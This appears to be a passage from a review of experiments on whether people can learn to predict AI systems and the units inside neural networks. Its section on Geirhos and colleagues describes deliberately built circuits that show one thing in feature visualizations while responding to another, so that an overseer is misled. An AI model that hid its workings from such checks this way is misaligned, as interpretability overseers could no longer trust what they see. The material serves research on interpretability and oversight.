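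If the network had found no bus or train in the original image, blurring the image didn't change its answer. Five of the six people without heat maps mentioned this in their own descriptions, but only one in eight of those with standard heat maps did. One person with heat maps wrote that the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". The maps may have led people to interpret single images when a simple overall pattern would have been more useful.

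Heat maps can help a lot when they reveal such a pattern. In the husky and wolf experiment by Colin and colleagues, people who trained with Grad-CAM heat maps scored 84.1% in the last round, against 62.9% for those who trained without explanations. Participants saw no heat maps for the test photographs, though they could look back at the training examples. They needed to know little more than that the classifier used the background, which a heat map shows clearly by highlighting the snow.

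The benefit was smaller on photographs of leaves from two plant families, where the best group scored 86.3% in the last round, against 78.6% without explanations. None of the six heat-map methods helped on photographs of two kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows which parts of an image influence the network but not what it responds to there. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the shape, size or color of the ears determines the answer. The methods also helped less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike, which is consistent with this suggestion.

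### Would better explanations or longer training help?

Inaccurate explanations may have caused some of these failures. Methods such as LIME only approximate what a network does, and users can't normally check how closely. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating a classifier, so they knew exactly what decided each answer. The classifier sorted jagged line graphs by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map marked the stretch. The 200 participants practiced on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted its answers for 20 more with heat maps but no feedback.

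When the map marked exactly the right stretch, people averaged 69.0% accuracy. With 85% overlap, they averaged 62.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. With 70% overlap, they averaged 54.4%, which is close to guessing, so people can learn almost nothing from a map that is mostly right. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, so people with a flawed map couldn't rely on their own impression of it.

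Even with perfect maps, some people reached high scores while others stayed near chance, so the average of 69% describes few of them. Only 14 of 51 could say afterwards that the classifier used peaks and valleys. The group's average rose clearly above chance within seven practice graphs, so those who worked out the pattern probably did so quickly.

Small samples could also hide real benefits. Hase and Bansal had about four tests for each combination of subject and explanation, and in 18 of their 20 comparisons, the confidence interval includes gains of more than ten points. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people in each group and found clear benefits in the husky and leaf tasks. But groups of the same size showed no benefit in the fox task, so larger samples won't show a benefit for every explanation.

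The learning phases were also short. Some of the undergraduates told Hase and Bansal that by the time they made their predictions, they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples. The hotel-review study avoided this problem by mixing training with testing. It also gave people far more practice, but they still couldn't predict BERT. That makes it less likely that another hour would be enough, at least for a classifier whose answer depends on many small cues. Alqaraawi and colleagues call for studies that last several days or weeks, so that people can explore a large set of images. None of the studies here followed people for that long.

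## Which systems can people learn to predict?

Given explanations, people learned to predict the husky classifier but not the hotel-review classifier. Both the explanations and the classifiers differed. The husky classifier relied on the background of a photograph, while the hotel-review classifier relied on many small cues.

Popowski and colleagues argue that differences like this matter more than the amount of computation. According to their theory, people can predict an algorithm, however complex, if and only if it is available, compact and aligned.

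An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes to mind easily, because people expect it or can see it at work. Someone wondering why a post is at the top of a social media feed will soon think of the number of likes, but probably not the number of commas. An algorithm is compact if it reflects a single idea, or several that people treat as one, such as likes, views and replies grouped together as popularity. Compactness depends on the person, since a doctor may treat as one idea a cluster of symptoms that others see as a long list. An algorithm is aligned if a person who applies the idea gets the same result as the algorithm. An algorithm that ranks posts by humor is not aligned if it makes many mistakes, or if people disagree about what is funny.

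### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

To test the theory, Popowski and colleagues built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X and judged which conditions each one met. These are five of them:

| The algorithm ranks posts by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | yes | yes | yes |
| Severe toxicity, as rated by a neural network | yes | yes | yes |
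| Commas as a share of all punctuation | no | yes | yes |
| Writing quality, in normal or reverse order depending on the post's likes | yes | no | yes |
| Number of likes, with some posts' ranks swapped at random | yes | yes | no |

The 1,250 participants, about 50 per algorithm, first studied a feed for at least a minute. It showed six posts that their algorithm ranked near the top and six that it ranked near the bottom, and they could ask for more posts. Nobody told them the rule. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, 10 times with feedback and 30 times without. Each pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so the choice was easy for anyone who knew the rule.

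People averaged 85% accuracy on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other twenty. Guessing would give 50%. Even on the least predictable of the five, people scored 79.6%, compared with 61.6% on the most predictable of the twenty.

An algorithm's complexity made little difference to how well people could predict it. One of the five algorithms used the language model GPT-4o to rate writing quality. Another ranked posts by their first-person pronouns, which only requires counting, but people did little better than chance at predicting it.

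Anyone told that the feed depends on commas can count them, but the participants had to think of the rule themselves from only a short look at the feed and ten practice rounds. Popowski and colleagues note that users can come to think of an unfamiliar rule over time, as they share their theories.

The experiment didn't test people before they saw the feed, so some of the 85% may come from expectations they already had, such as popular posts coming first.

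### Finding the rule is harder than applying it

After the test, participants described the rule they thought the algorithm followed, and two researchers compared each description with the real rule. People whose description matched completely had predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, and those with a close match had predicted 90%. Only 133 people (11%) had a close or complete match, and 125 of them were predicting one of the five algorithms that met every condition. For every algorithm except the likes algorithm, most people used a rule other than the real one.

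Their wrong guesses mostly involved familiar features. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and replies, 44% thought it used them. More than 50 people said they had added features to their theory when practice proved it wrong. One started with posting time, then added replies and reposts, then wondered about political content. People rarely worked out how such features combined, which made their theories hard to disprove and of little use for prediction. People with completely wrong theories averaged 55%.

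People can predict well with a wrong theory. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. Among the posts used, those with more likes also had more replies, reposts and views, so someone who ranked posts by replies would match the algorithm that ranked them by likes. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns predicted almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old, which would not work with a different set of posts.

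An earlier version of the experiment partly contradicted the theory for the same reason. One algorithm ranked posts by likes divided by views, and people predicted its rankings well above chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. Many people used other rules that happened to give similar results. In a follow-up, the researchers chose posts for which those rules didn't work, and accuracy fell. They then dropped the algorithm from the main experiment, partly because a rule with two features was a borderline case.

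Their explanation is plausible, but the episode points to a weakness in the theory. The researchers judged for themselves which algorithms were available and compact, so if people unexpectedly learn to predict a complicated rule, someone can always say it was compact after all. Popowski and colleagues suggest more objective measures, such as asking people to list the rules that a feed brings to mind, but didn't use them in this experiment.

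### Learning when a system fails

An aligned algorithm does what a person applying the same idea would do, so the theory mainly covers systems that work as expected. Popowski and colleagues treat predicting errors as a separate task, which may require knowing more about how the system works.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to study how people learn a program's errors. (Gagan Bansal, the lead author, is not the Bansal who worked with Hase.) Players checked objects on an assembly line for defects, with advice from a program called Marvin. If they accepted Marvin's verdict, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead press a button that computed the correct answer, but this earned nothing. The researchers chose at random what counted as a defect, so players couldn't judge the objects themselves. To make money,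 they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to distrust those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally realized that color didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

Players earned less when the errors followed a more complicated pattern, such as "red squares and small circles" instead of "red squares". They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider. Bansal and colleagues show these differences in a chart but don't give their exact size.

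Players also did better when Marvin was wrong only on objects that fit the pattern. In three versions of the game, Marvin was wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of those objects and on none of the others. The share of players who made the best choice rose during these games and eventually reached 100%. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to 50%.

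The payments may explain part of that last result. When Marvin was never wrong outside the pattern, accepting its verdict there always earned 4 cents. In the fourth version, accepting it earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, with a 15% chance of losing 16, so even a player who knew the pattern might have preferred the button. The experiment also had only 25 players per version, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter, which makes learning look easier than it was.

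### A simple rule that runs the wrong way

A simple, consistent rule can still be hard to learn if it is the opposite of what people expect. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, then a simulated AI's answer about which color had the most dots, along with its confidence. Over 50 trials, people judged whether the AI was right and got feedback immediately after each judgment. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

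For one group, high confidence meant the AI was probably right. Its accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. Two other groups had an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, and they reached 87% and 88%. For the fourth group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. This group started at 42% and reached only 69%.

The score was equally informative in all four cases, and someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. The gap therefore comes from what people expected, which supports the idea that availability matters. The fourth group was also split in a way that its average doesn't show. By the end, 44% of its members still scored 60% or less, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. The session took about nine minutes, so some of them might have learned with more practice.

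### Counting steps and teaching how a system works

Slack and colleagues tested a more mechanical measure of difficulty, the number of operations a model performs on a given input. In their example, the same decision tree performs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. They expected people to become slower and less accurate as the number of operations grew.

People did become slower, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. It showed no clear trend for neural networks or for logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a yes or no. The examples for those two models may have varied too little in length to show a trend. People were most accurate with decision trees, where 64% got both the original question and the "what if" question right, compared with 46% for logistic regression and 36% for neural networks. Guessing would give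 25%.

Someone who predicts from experience skips these operations, which is why people could predict some of the feeds that depended on a language model.

If a rule is hard to guess, teaching it may help. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people used a music recommender called AuPair for five days. Everyone learned how to operate it, and half also got a 15-minute lesson on how it chose songs, including that it treated artists as similar if people described them in similar words. Participants then answered six questions about which adjustment would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more music like the Beatles.

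The people who had the lesson did better on the questions, right after it and five days later. Using AuPair for five days didn't significantly improve either group's understanding. It did make the group without the lesson more confident. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other group's 5.3. Nobody had to predict which song would come next, and AuPair grouped artists by similarity rather than using a neural network. Still, the result suggests that a short lesson can teach people things about a system that they wouldn't pick up by using it.

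### How a large language model compares

A language model can meet all three conditions when it has one narrow job. For example, Popowski and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how factual a post was, and its instructions were in effect a short description of its behavior. No short description covers everything a general chatbot does, such as writing poems, fixing code and answering medical questions.

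A short description may not cover its errors either. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school math problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who knew that weakness would still fail to predict almost nine in ten of its errors. Sorting the problems differently might reveal other patterns, and both models are now old.

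Randomness also limits prediction. A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model gives its most common answer to a prompt 70% of the time, even someone who knows the probability of every answer can't guess right more than 70% of the time on average.

A model's results can vary widely when it repeats the same long task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested models five times on each of a set of programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but did so all five times on only 9 of them. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, earning full marks at least once on 36 tasks and all five times on 15 of them.

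Short answers can be much more stable. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer two survey questions as a described person would, ten times each, with the randomness turned down. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

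*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that rephrasing a task without changing its meaning affects how well many models do, though the newest ones are somewhat less affected. It also found that agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) tend to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. A person might therefore learn to predict roughly what an agent will do, but not the order in which it will do it.

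Some errors recur. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by four models. On the hardest questions, there were 61 cases in which a model approached a question in nearly the same way every time. In 52 of these, its answers were marked wrong, though about 30% of those were correct but worded differently. The results with Marvin suggest that people could learn to expect recurring errors, but only if the errors follow a pattern across questions and people find that pattern before the developer replaces the model.

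## Predicting activity inside a network

In the easiest tests, people predict the activity of a single unit inside a network very well. They do much worse when the inputs are less extreme, or when they have to identify which part of an input matters.

Most of these tests use image networks, and the unit is usually a channel. A channel applies the same small calculation at every position in a picture, and experimenters average the results to get a single activation. One channel may respond to stripes and another to dogs' faces. Nobody chooses what a channel responds to, so researchers have to work it out from pictures that activate it strongly.

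Researchers can find pictures that strongly activate a unit by running thousands of photographs through the network and keeping those with the highest activation. They can also make new ones, a technique called feature visualization. A program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. The result tends to look noisy, so researchers add rules that favor more natural-looking images.

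In theory, synthetic images should be more informative than photographs. Photographs that strongly activate a feather detector mostly show birds, so they also contain beaks, claws and sky, and a viewer can't tell which feature the unit responds to. A synthetic image should contain only what raises the unit's activation.

### Which photograph excites the unit?

Borowski tested this idea on Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In the main version of the test, participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a channel and nine that produced very low activations, then chose which of two new photographs also excited it. The experimenters described the exciting images to people with no technical background as a computer program's "favorite images".

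The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with image networks. They scored 82% with synthetic reference images, the method under test, and 92% with photographs, which were meant only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A second experiment, with 10 experts and 13 lay people, varied how many reference images participants saw:

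| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One that excites the channel | 64% | 73% |
| Nine that excite it and nine with very low activations | 72% | 91% |

In the bottom row, the score for photographs matches the one from the first experiment, but the score for synthetic images is ten points lower. The two experiments used partly different channels, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, the benefit of synthetic images is less certain than it appears from the 82% alone.

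Experts and lay people did not differ significantly (p = .44), though with only 23 participants the study could have missed a modest difference. A large difference would be surprising, because the task mostly consists of spotting what a set of pictures has in common, which doesn't require knowing what a channel is.

Everyone got some channels right, typically those with a clear object part or shape in their reference images. On the hardest channels, whose reference images had no obvious common feature, only four people in ten chose correctly. Nine in ten succeeded on the same channels when they saw the other kind of reference image, so a channel can seem incomprehensible just because of the pictures chosen to represent it. It also isn't always clear how people succeeded. Borowski reports being "often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

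The photographs were chosen to make the test easy, because the aim was to measure the best performance people could reach. The network processed 50,000 photographs. In the nine-image version, the right answer came from the 110 with the highest activation and the wrong answer from the 20 with the lowest. A score of 92% means that people can tell the extremes apart, but nearly all photographs fall in between.

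### Did people improve with practice?

Participants found out the right answer after every trial, as in the feedback training with Vicki. But each trial in a block was about a different channel, so what they learned about one channel didn't help them with the next. They could only get better at the task in general, for example by learning to compare colors and textures as well as objects.

Most participants said they had changed their strategy during the session, and the lay participants in particular said the feedback had helped. The study doesn't report whether accuracy rose over the session. In the first experiment, people repeated six trials of each type at the end. Their accuracy was slightly higher the second time with photographs and slightly lower with synthetic images. Many remembered the repeated trials, so the small increase may not reflect any learning about the network.

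In a later study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) barred people from taking part twice because learning could bias their comparison of different networks. A technical problem let some people in again, and the published data include 10,570 answers that the researchers rejected only because the person had already taken part. Those answers might show whether people do better in a second session.

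The experiments in this section measured how well people predict the behavior of a unit that is new to them. None tested whether people can learn a unit's behavior, which would require repeated predictions about the same unit. For example, participants could predict its activation for fifty photographs, with feedback, and then for fifty new ones.

### Which part of the picture matters?

People can choose the right photograph even when they are wrong about what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still pick the right photograph nearly every time, because photographs of dogs usually show their eyes.

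To detect such mistakes, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel, made two copies, and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed the square where it lowered the channel's activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes, for example, can look for the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

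The main experiment had five groups of 50 online workers. Each person made 18 choices without feedback, after a short practice round. One group had no reference images. The other four saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most to the channel. The group with no reference images scored 60%. The other four scored between 66% and 68%, with no significant differences among them, even though the blurred photographs came close to showing the answer.

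Most of these scores reflect common sense rather than knowledge of the channel. A person would score about 63% by always picking the copy with the main object uncovered, or by always picking the copy in which the square hides the plainer area, such as a patch of blue sky. The reference images therefore added only three to five points to what a person could score with a simple rule.

Two of the researchers also took the test, answering 900 questions each, and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers. The researchers had designed the task and had every reason to concentrate, so carelessness or confusion among the workers can't explain much of the low scores. But like the workers, the researchers got no feedback on their answers, so their results are weak evidence about the value of training.

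Some questions may have given people little information to use. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in how strongly they excited the channel. It also varied a lot between channels, with people doing well on one that seemed to respond to something yellow and black and scoring close to chance on many others.

### Can better pictures help?

Standard feature visualization works poorly on many newer networks, where it fills the image with fine, meaningless detail. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, MACO, to prevent this. Any image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at their average values in real photographs, which contain little fine detail, and adjusts only the positions.

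Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people for a version of the test with covered pictures, excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, and analyzed the answers of the other 174. One group saw no reference images, one saw images made by the older method, and two saw MACO images, one with a mask that faded out the less important areas and one without it.

The MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a right answer with the mask and multiplied them by 2.5 without it. A person who would be right 60% of the time without reference images would be right about 75% to 79% of the time with the MACO images. The older method's images made no significant difference. People also found one of the three networks, a newer type called a vision transformer (ViT), harder to predict than the other two.

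This is a clear improvement, but the study tested an easier kind of unit. All the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a category such as broccoli or cowboy boots. Someone who recognizes the synthetic image as broccoli can answer by finding the broccoli in the photograph. A channel in the middle of a network may not correspond to anything people have a name for. The study also had no group that saw photographs instead of synthetic images, so it doesn't show whether MACO images are better than photographs, which beat synthetic images in Borowski's experiments.

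The position of the squares also affects scores. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the original test, and people who saw no reference images averaged 83%. One of the two squares often covered only background, which revealed the answer. For the main study, they moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable, even though the tasks look almost the same.

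### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

One might expect newer networks to be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so there is less need for one unit to respond to several things. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on similar features.

In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by giving Borowski's task to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

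Neither a network's size nor its training data made a practical difference to people's scores. People scored about 80% on every network when they had photographs as references. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ViT and ConvNeXt, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time. With synthetic reference images, people tended to score lower on networks that classified photographs more accurately.

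More importantly, accuracy fell when the researchers repeated the test for two of the networks with new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. These still activate the unit more than about 99% of photographs do. The drop was sharp for people with photographs as references, and people with synthetic images did little better than chance. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile.

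This could be unfair to the participants if milder photographs excite a unit for a different reason than extreme ones. A unit might respond very strongly to cats and moderately to cars, and then nine pictures of cats wouldn't help someone choose a car. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate clusters in the activations, which would suggest this problem, but found a smooth curve with a single peak. That makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because responses to two kinds of picture can overlap and form one smooth curve.

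The units that people predicted best with extreme photographs were not reliably the ones they predicted best with milder photographs. High scores on the easier test with extreme photographs are therefore a poor guide to which units people understand more generally.

Checking every unit this way would also be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that checking the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, and GoogLeNet is tiny by current standards.

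### Why success on one unit doesn't guarantee the next

Researchers can test only a sample of units, so they have to assume that the method works similarly on the rest. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show that this assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for feature visualization. They call a visualization method unreliable if two units can have the same picture but behave differently on real inputs. Anyone who predicts from the picture alone will make the same prediction for both units and be wrong about at least one.

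They built such units to prove that this can happen. One design combines a unit that responds to feathers, a unit that responds to donuts, and a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The classifier shuts off the donut branch for photographs and the feather branch for synthetic images, so the combined unit responds to feathers in photographs and to donuts in synthetic images. Feature visualization starts from noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph, so it produces a picture of a donut. A person who trusts this picture will wrongly expect the unit to respond to photographs of donuts.

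Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1. They could then swap the units' pictures, or make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second design, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same picture without changing that network's accuracy.

Ordinary networks don't contain these tricks, but synthetic images may still misrepresent how they work. If a synthetic picture of a cat shows how a network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. However, Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic images mostly take a different path through the network than photographs do. Borowski's synthetic images also excited channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did.

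They also prove that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only for someone who already knows a lot about the network's structure. If researchers choose units at random, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, the average score in a human experiment is still a fair estimate for the other units in the layers they sampled. But the average doesn't show whether a particular unit's visualization is misleading, which an overseer would need to know if that unit mattered.

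### Predicting a chatbot's traits from its instructions

In language models, researchers often study patterns across many units rather than single units. The activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, and a trait such as empathy may correspond to a direction, which is a particular pattern of higher and lower values across that list. Directions can also represent other things, such as the chess concepts researchers extracted from AlphaZero's activations.

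Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested whether people could predict how strongly a chatbot's written instructions would activate such directions. The direction for a trait is called a persona vector, and for empathy the researchers computed it as follows:

1. A language model wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for deep understanding and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job.
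2. A small chatbot model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responded to every situation under every instruction, giving 400 responses. The researchers recorded its activations.
3. A third model rated the empathy in each response from 0 to 100. The researchers kept the responses that matched their instructions, meaning those above 50 for understanding and below 50 for detachment.
4. They averaged the activations separately for the two groups and subtracted the detached average from the empathetic one. The difference is the persona vector.

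To score new instructions, they took the model's activations at the end of the text, **a**, and measured how far these point along the persona vector, **b**:

*s* = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line is the length of **b**. For example, if **b** had only two numbers, (3, 4), its length would be 5. Instructions with activations of (2, 1) would then score (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and those with (−2, −1) would score −2, meaning that they point toward detachment. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that 1 and −1 were the scores of the most extreme instructions they had generated for the trait.

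In the experiment, 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot, then predicted its traits on eight scales from 0 to 10. Each scale had a trait at one end and its opposite at the other, for a total of 16 traits. Toxicity never appeared in the scores, which left 15.

People's predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits. They overestimated most of the desirable traits, including empathy, encouragement, honesty and factual accuracy. They underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Their largest error was greatly underestimating seriousness, a neutral trait.

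The predictions were better than this suggests. On all 15 traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have instructions that scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. So people were fairly good at judging which instructions would produce more empathy, and were mainly wrong about the level. The level depends on how the researchers rescaled the scores, which participants had no way of knowing. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that converting answers from a coarse scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

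The scores are also imperfect measures of the traits. To check them, the researchers had a language model write instructions that called for each trait at five levels. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the persona vectors, including empathy. For sycophancy it explained a little over half, and for hallucination (making things up) only 34%. Honesty and factual accuracy are the opposite ends of these two scales, so the finding that people overestimate them rests on some of the weakest measurements. The scores also come from the instructions alone, before the chatbot has said anything.

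After making their predictions, 42 of the participants saw the scores in a circular chart. All participants then talked with their chatbot for up to ten minutes. Those who had seen the chart trusted the chatbot more afterwards (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the rest; p = .042). However, they had also been slightly, though not significantly, more trusting before seeing the chart, and trust changed by a similar amount in both groups, so the evidence that the chart caused the difference is weak.

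The study barely tested whether the chart improved prediction, and it found no sign that it did. Participants only rated how well they thought they could predict unintended behavior, and the two groups gave similar ratings. Participants did not predict the traits a second time. People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, another case in which people liked an explanation without any measured benefit. The team's later study of 246 chatbot users, described earlier, did test prediction and found a benefit.

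### Do neurons have a single job?

Researchers turned to directions partly because single neurons in language models seemed too confusing. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of inputs that seem unrelated. It gave the example of a neuron in Inception V1, an image network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first network's activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning.

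Several papers from 2026 suggest that this step may often be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that most neurons in image and language models are understandable as they are. He estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

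If that is right, people should do well on tests of single neurons, at least with suitable examples. But Cammarata's account of image networks doesn't fit easily with the human data. He reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet) were easy to interpret, and that later design changes raised the share to between 99% and 100%, with the same amount of training data and no increase in network size. The online workers in the 2023 study found newer designs no easier to predict than GoogLeNet.

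The two results may be compatible, because they measure different things. Cammarata spent months studying neurons with better tools, whereas the workers saw each unit once. The 2023 study also drew its units from many layers, not just the last. But a researcher's rating of a neuron as easy to interpret doesn't test whether anyone can predict its activity. Giving lay people Borowski's task with neurons from Cammarata's networks, especially with less extreme photographs, would help show whether the results conflict.

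Work at Anthropic suggests that such tests may be wrong to focus on what excites a neuron rather than on what it adds to a language model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They confirmed that a neuron may respond to unrelated inputs, but found that it added two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

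One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output toward the name "John". It does this in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the two texts would struggle to find a connection, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. They could probably guess the neuron's role at once if they also saw its effect on the output.

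Researchers could base a test on this finding by showing people a passage and asking which word a neuron makes more likely. People might do well on that question and badly on the usual one about which inputs activate the neuron. If so, a low score on the usual question would not mean that people can't understand the neuron.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), evaluates written descriptions of neurons with tests that could be adapted for people, including detection, simulation and input synthesis. In tests of this kind, a good description should make it possible to recognize inputs that excite the neuron, predict its activation, and write a new input that excites it. Writing an input would be a useful addition to the human experiments, because people can't do it just by matching pictures or passages.

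Language models can also do some of this work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons that might detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models. These results show that neurons carry usable information, but not that people can learn to predict their activity.

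Even if people could predict every neuron, they would still have to combine those predictions to predict the model's output. For each token (a word or part of a word), Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active neurons in each layer of one language model and switched off the others. The model's predictions stayed almost as good with 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer they tested. A person predicting the next word from these neurons would still have to consider 320 in every layer.

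The number of neurons needed for each token seems to grow as models get larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), reports a similar test on 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total.

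## Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Most people in the experiments so far were students or paid online workers, and most of the networks did things that people can do for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead gave four of the world's best chess players material from inside AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. The players chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying the material, and in 24 of 51 new positions afterwards. The gain is probably real, but it could just as easily come from better chess as from a better understanding of AlphaZero.

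DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who is winning. Its search procedure uses those numbers to explore many sequences of moves and replies, and settles on the most favorable one.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network's activations, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues looked instead for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people don't.

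### Finding a concept without knowing its name

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations, like the persona vectors described earlier. Finding a persona vector starts with a named trait, such as empathy. Nobody can name an unknown chess concept, so this search starts from the lines AlphaZero chose and the ones it passed over:

1. The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 61%. Whatever separates them is something the network learned late in training.
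2. For each position, they recorded the network's activations at every step of the line AlphaZero chose, and at every step of a worse line from the same search.
3. They looked for a direction that scores higher on the chosen line at every step and uses few units.

If **z**⁺ₜ stands for the activations after *t* steps of the chosen line, and **z**⁻ₜ for those after *t* steps of the worse one, the task is to find the direction **v** that satisfies

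minimize ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ for every *t*

Here ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in **v**, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small pushes most of those numbers to zero, so the direction is sparse.

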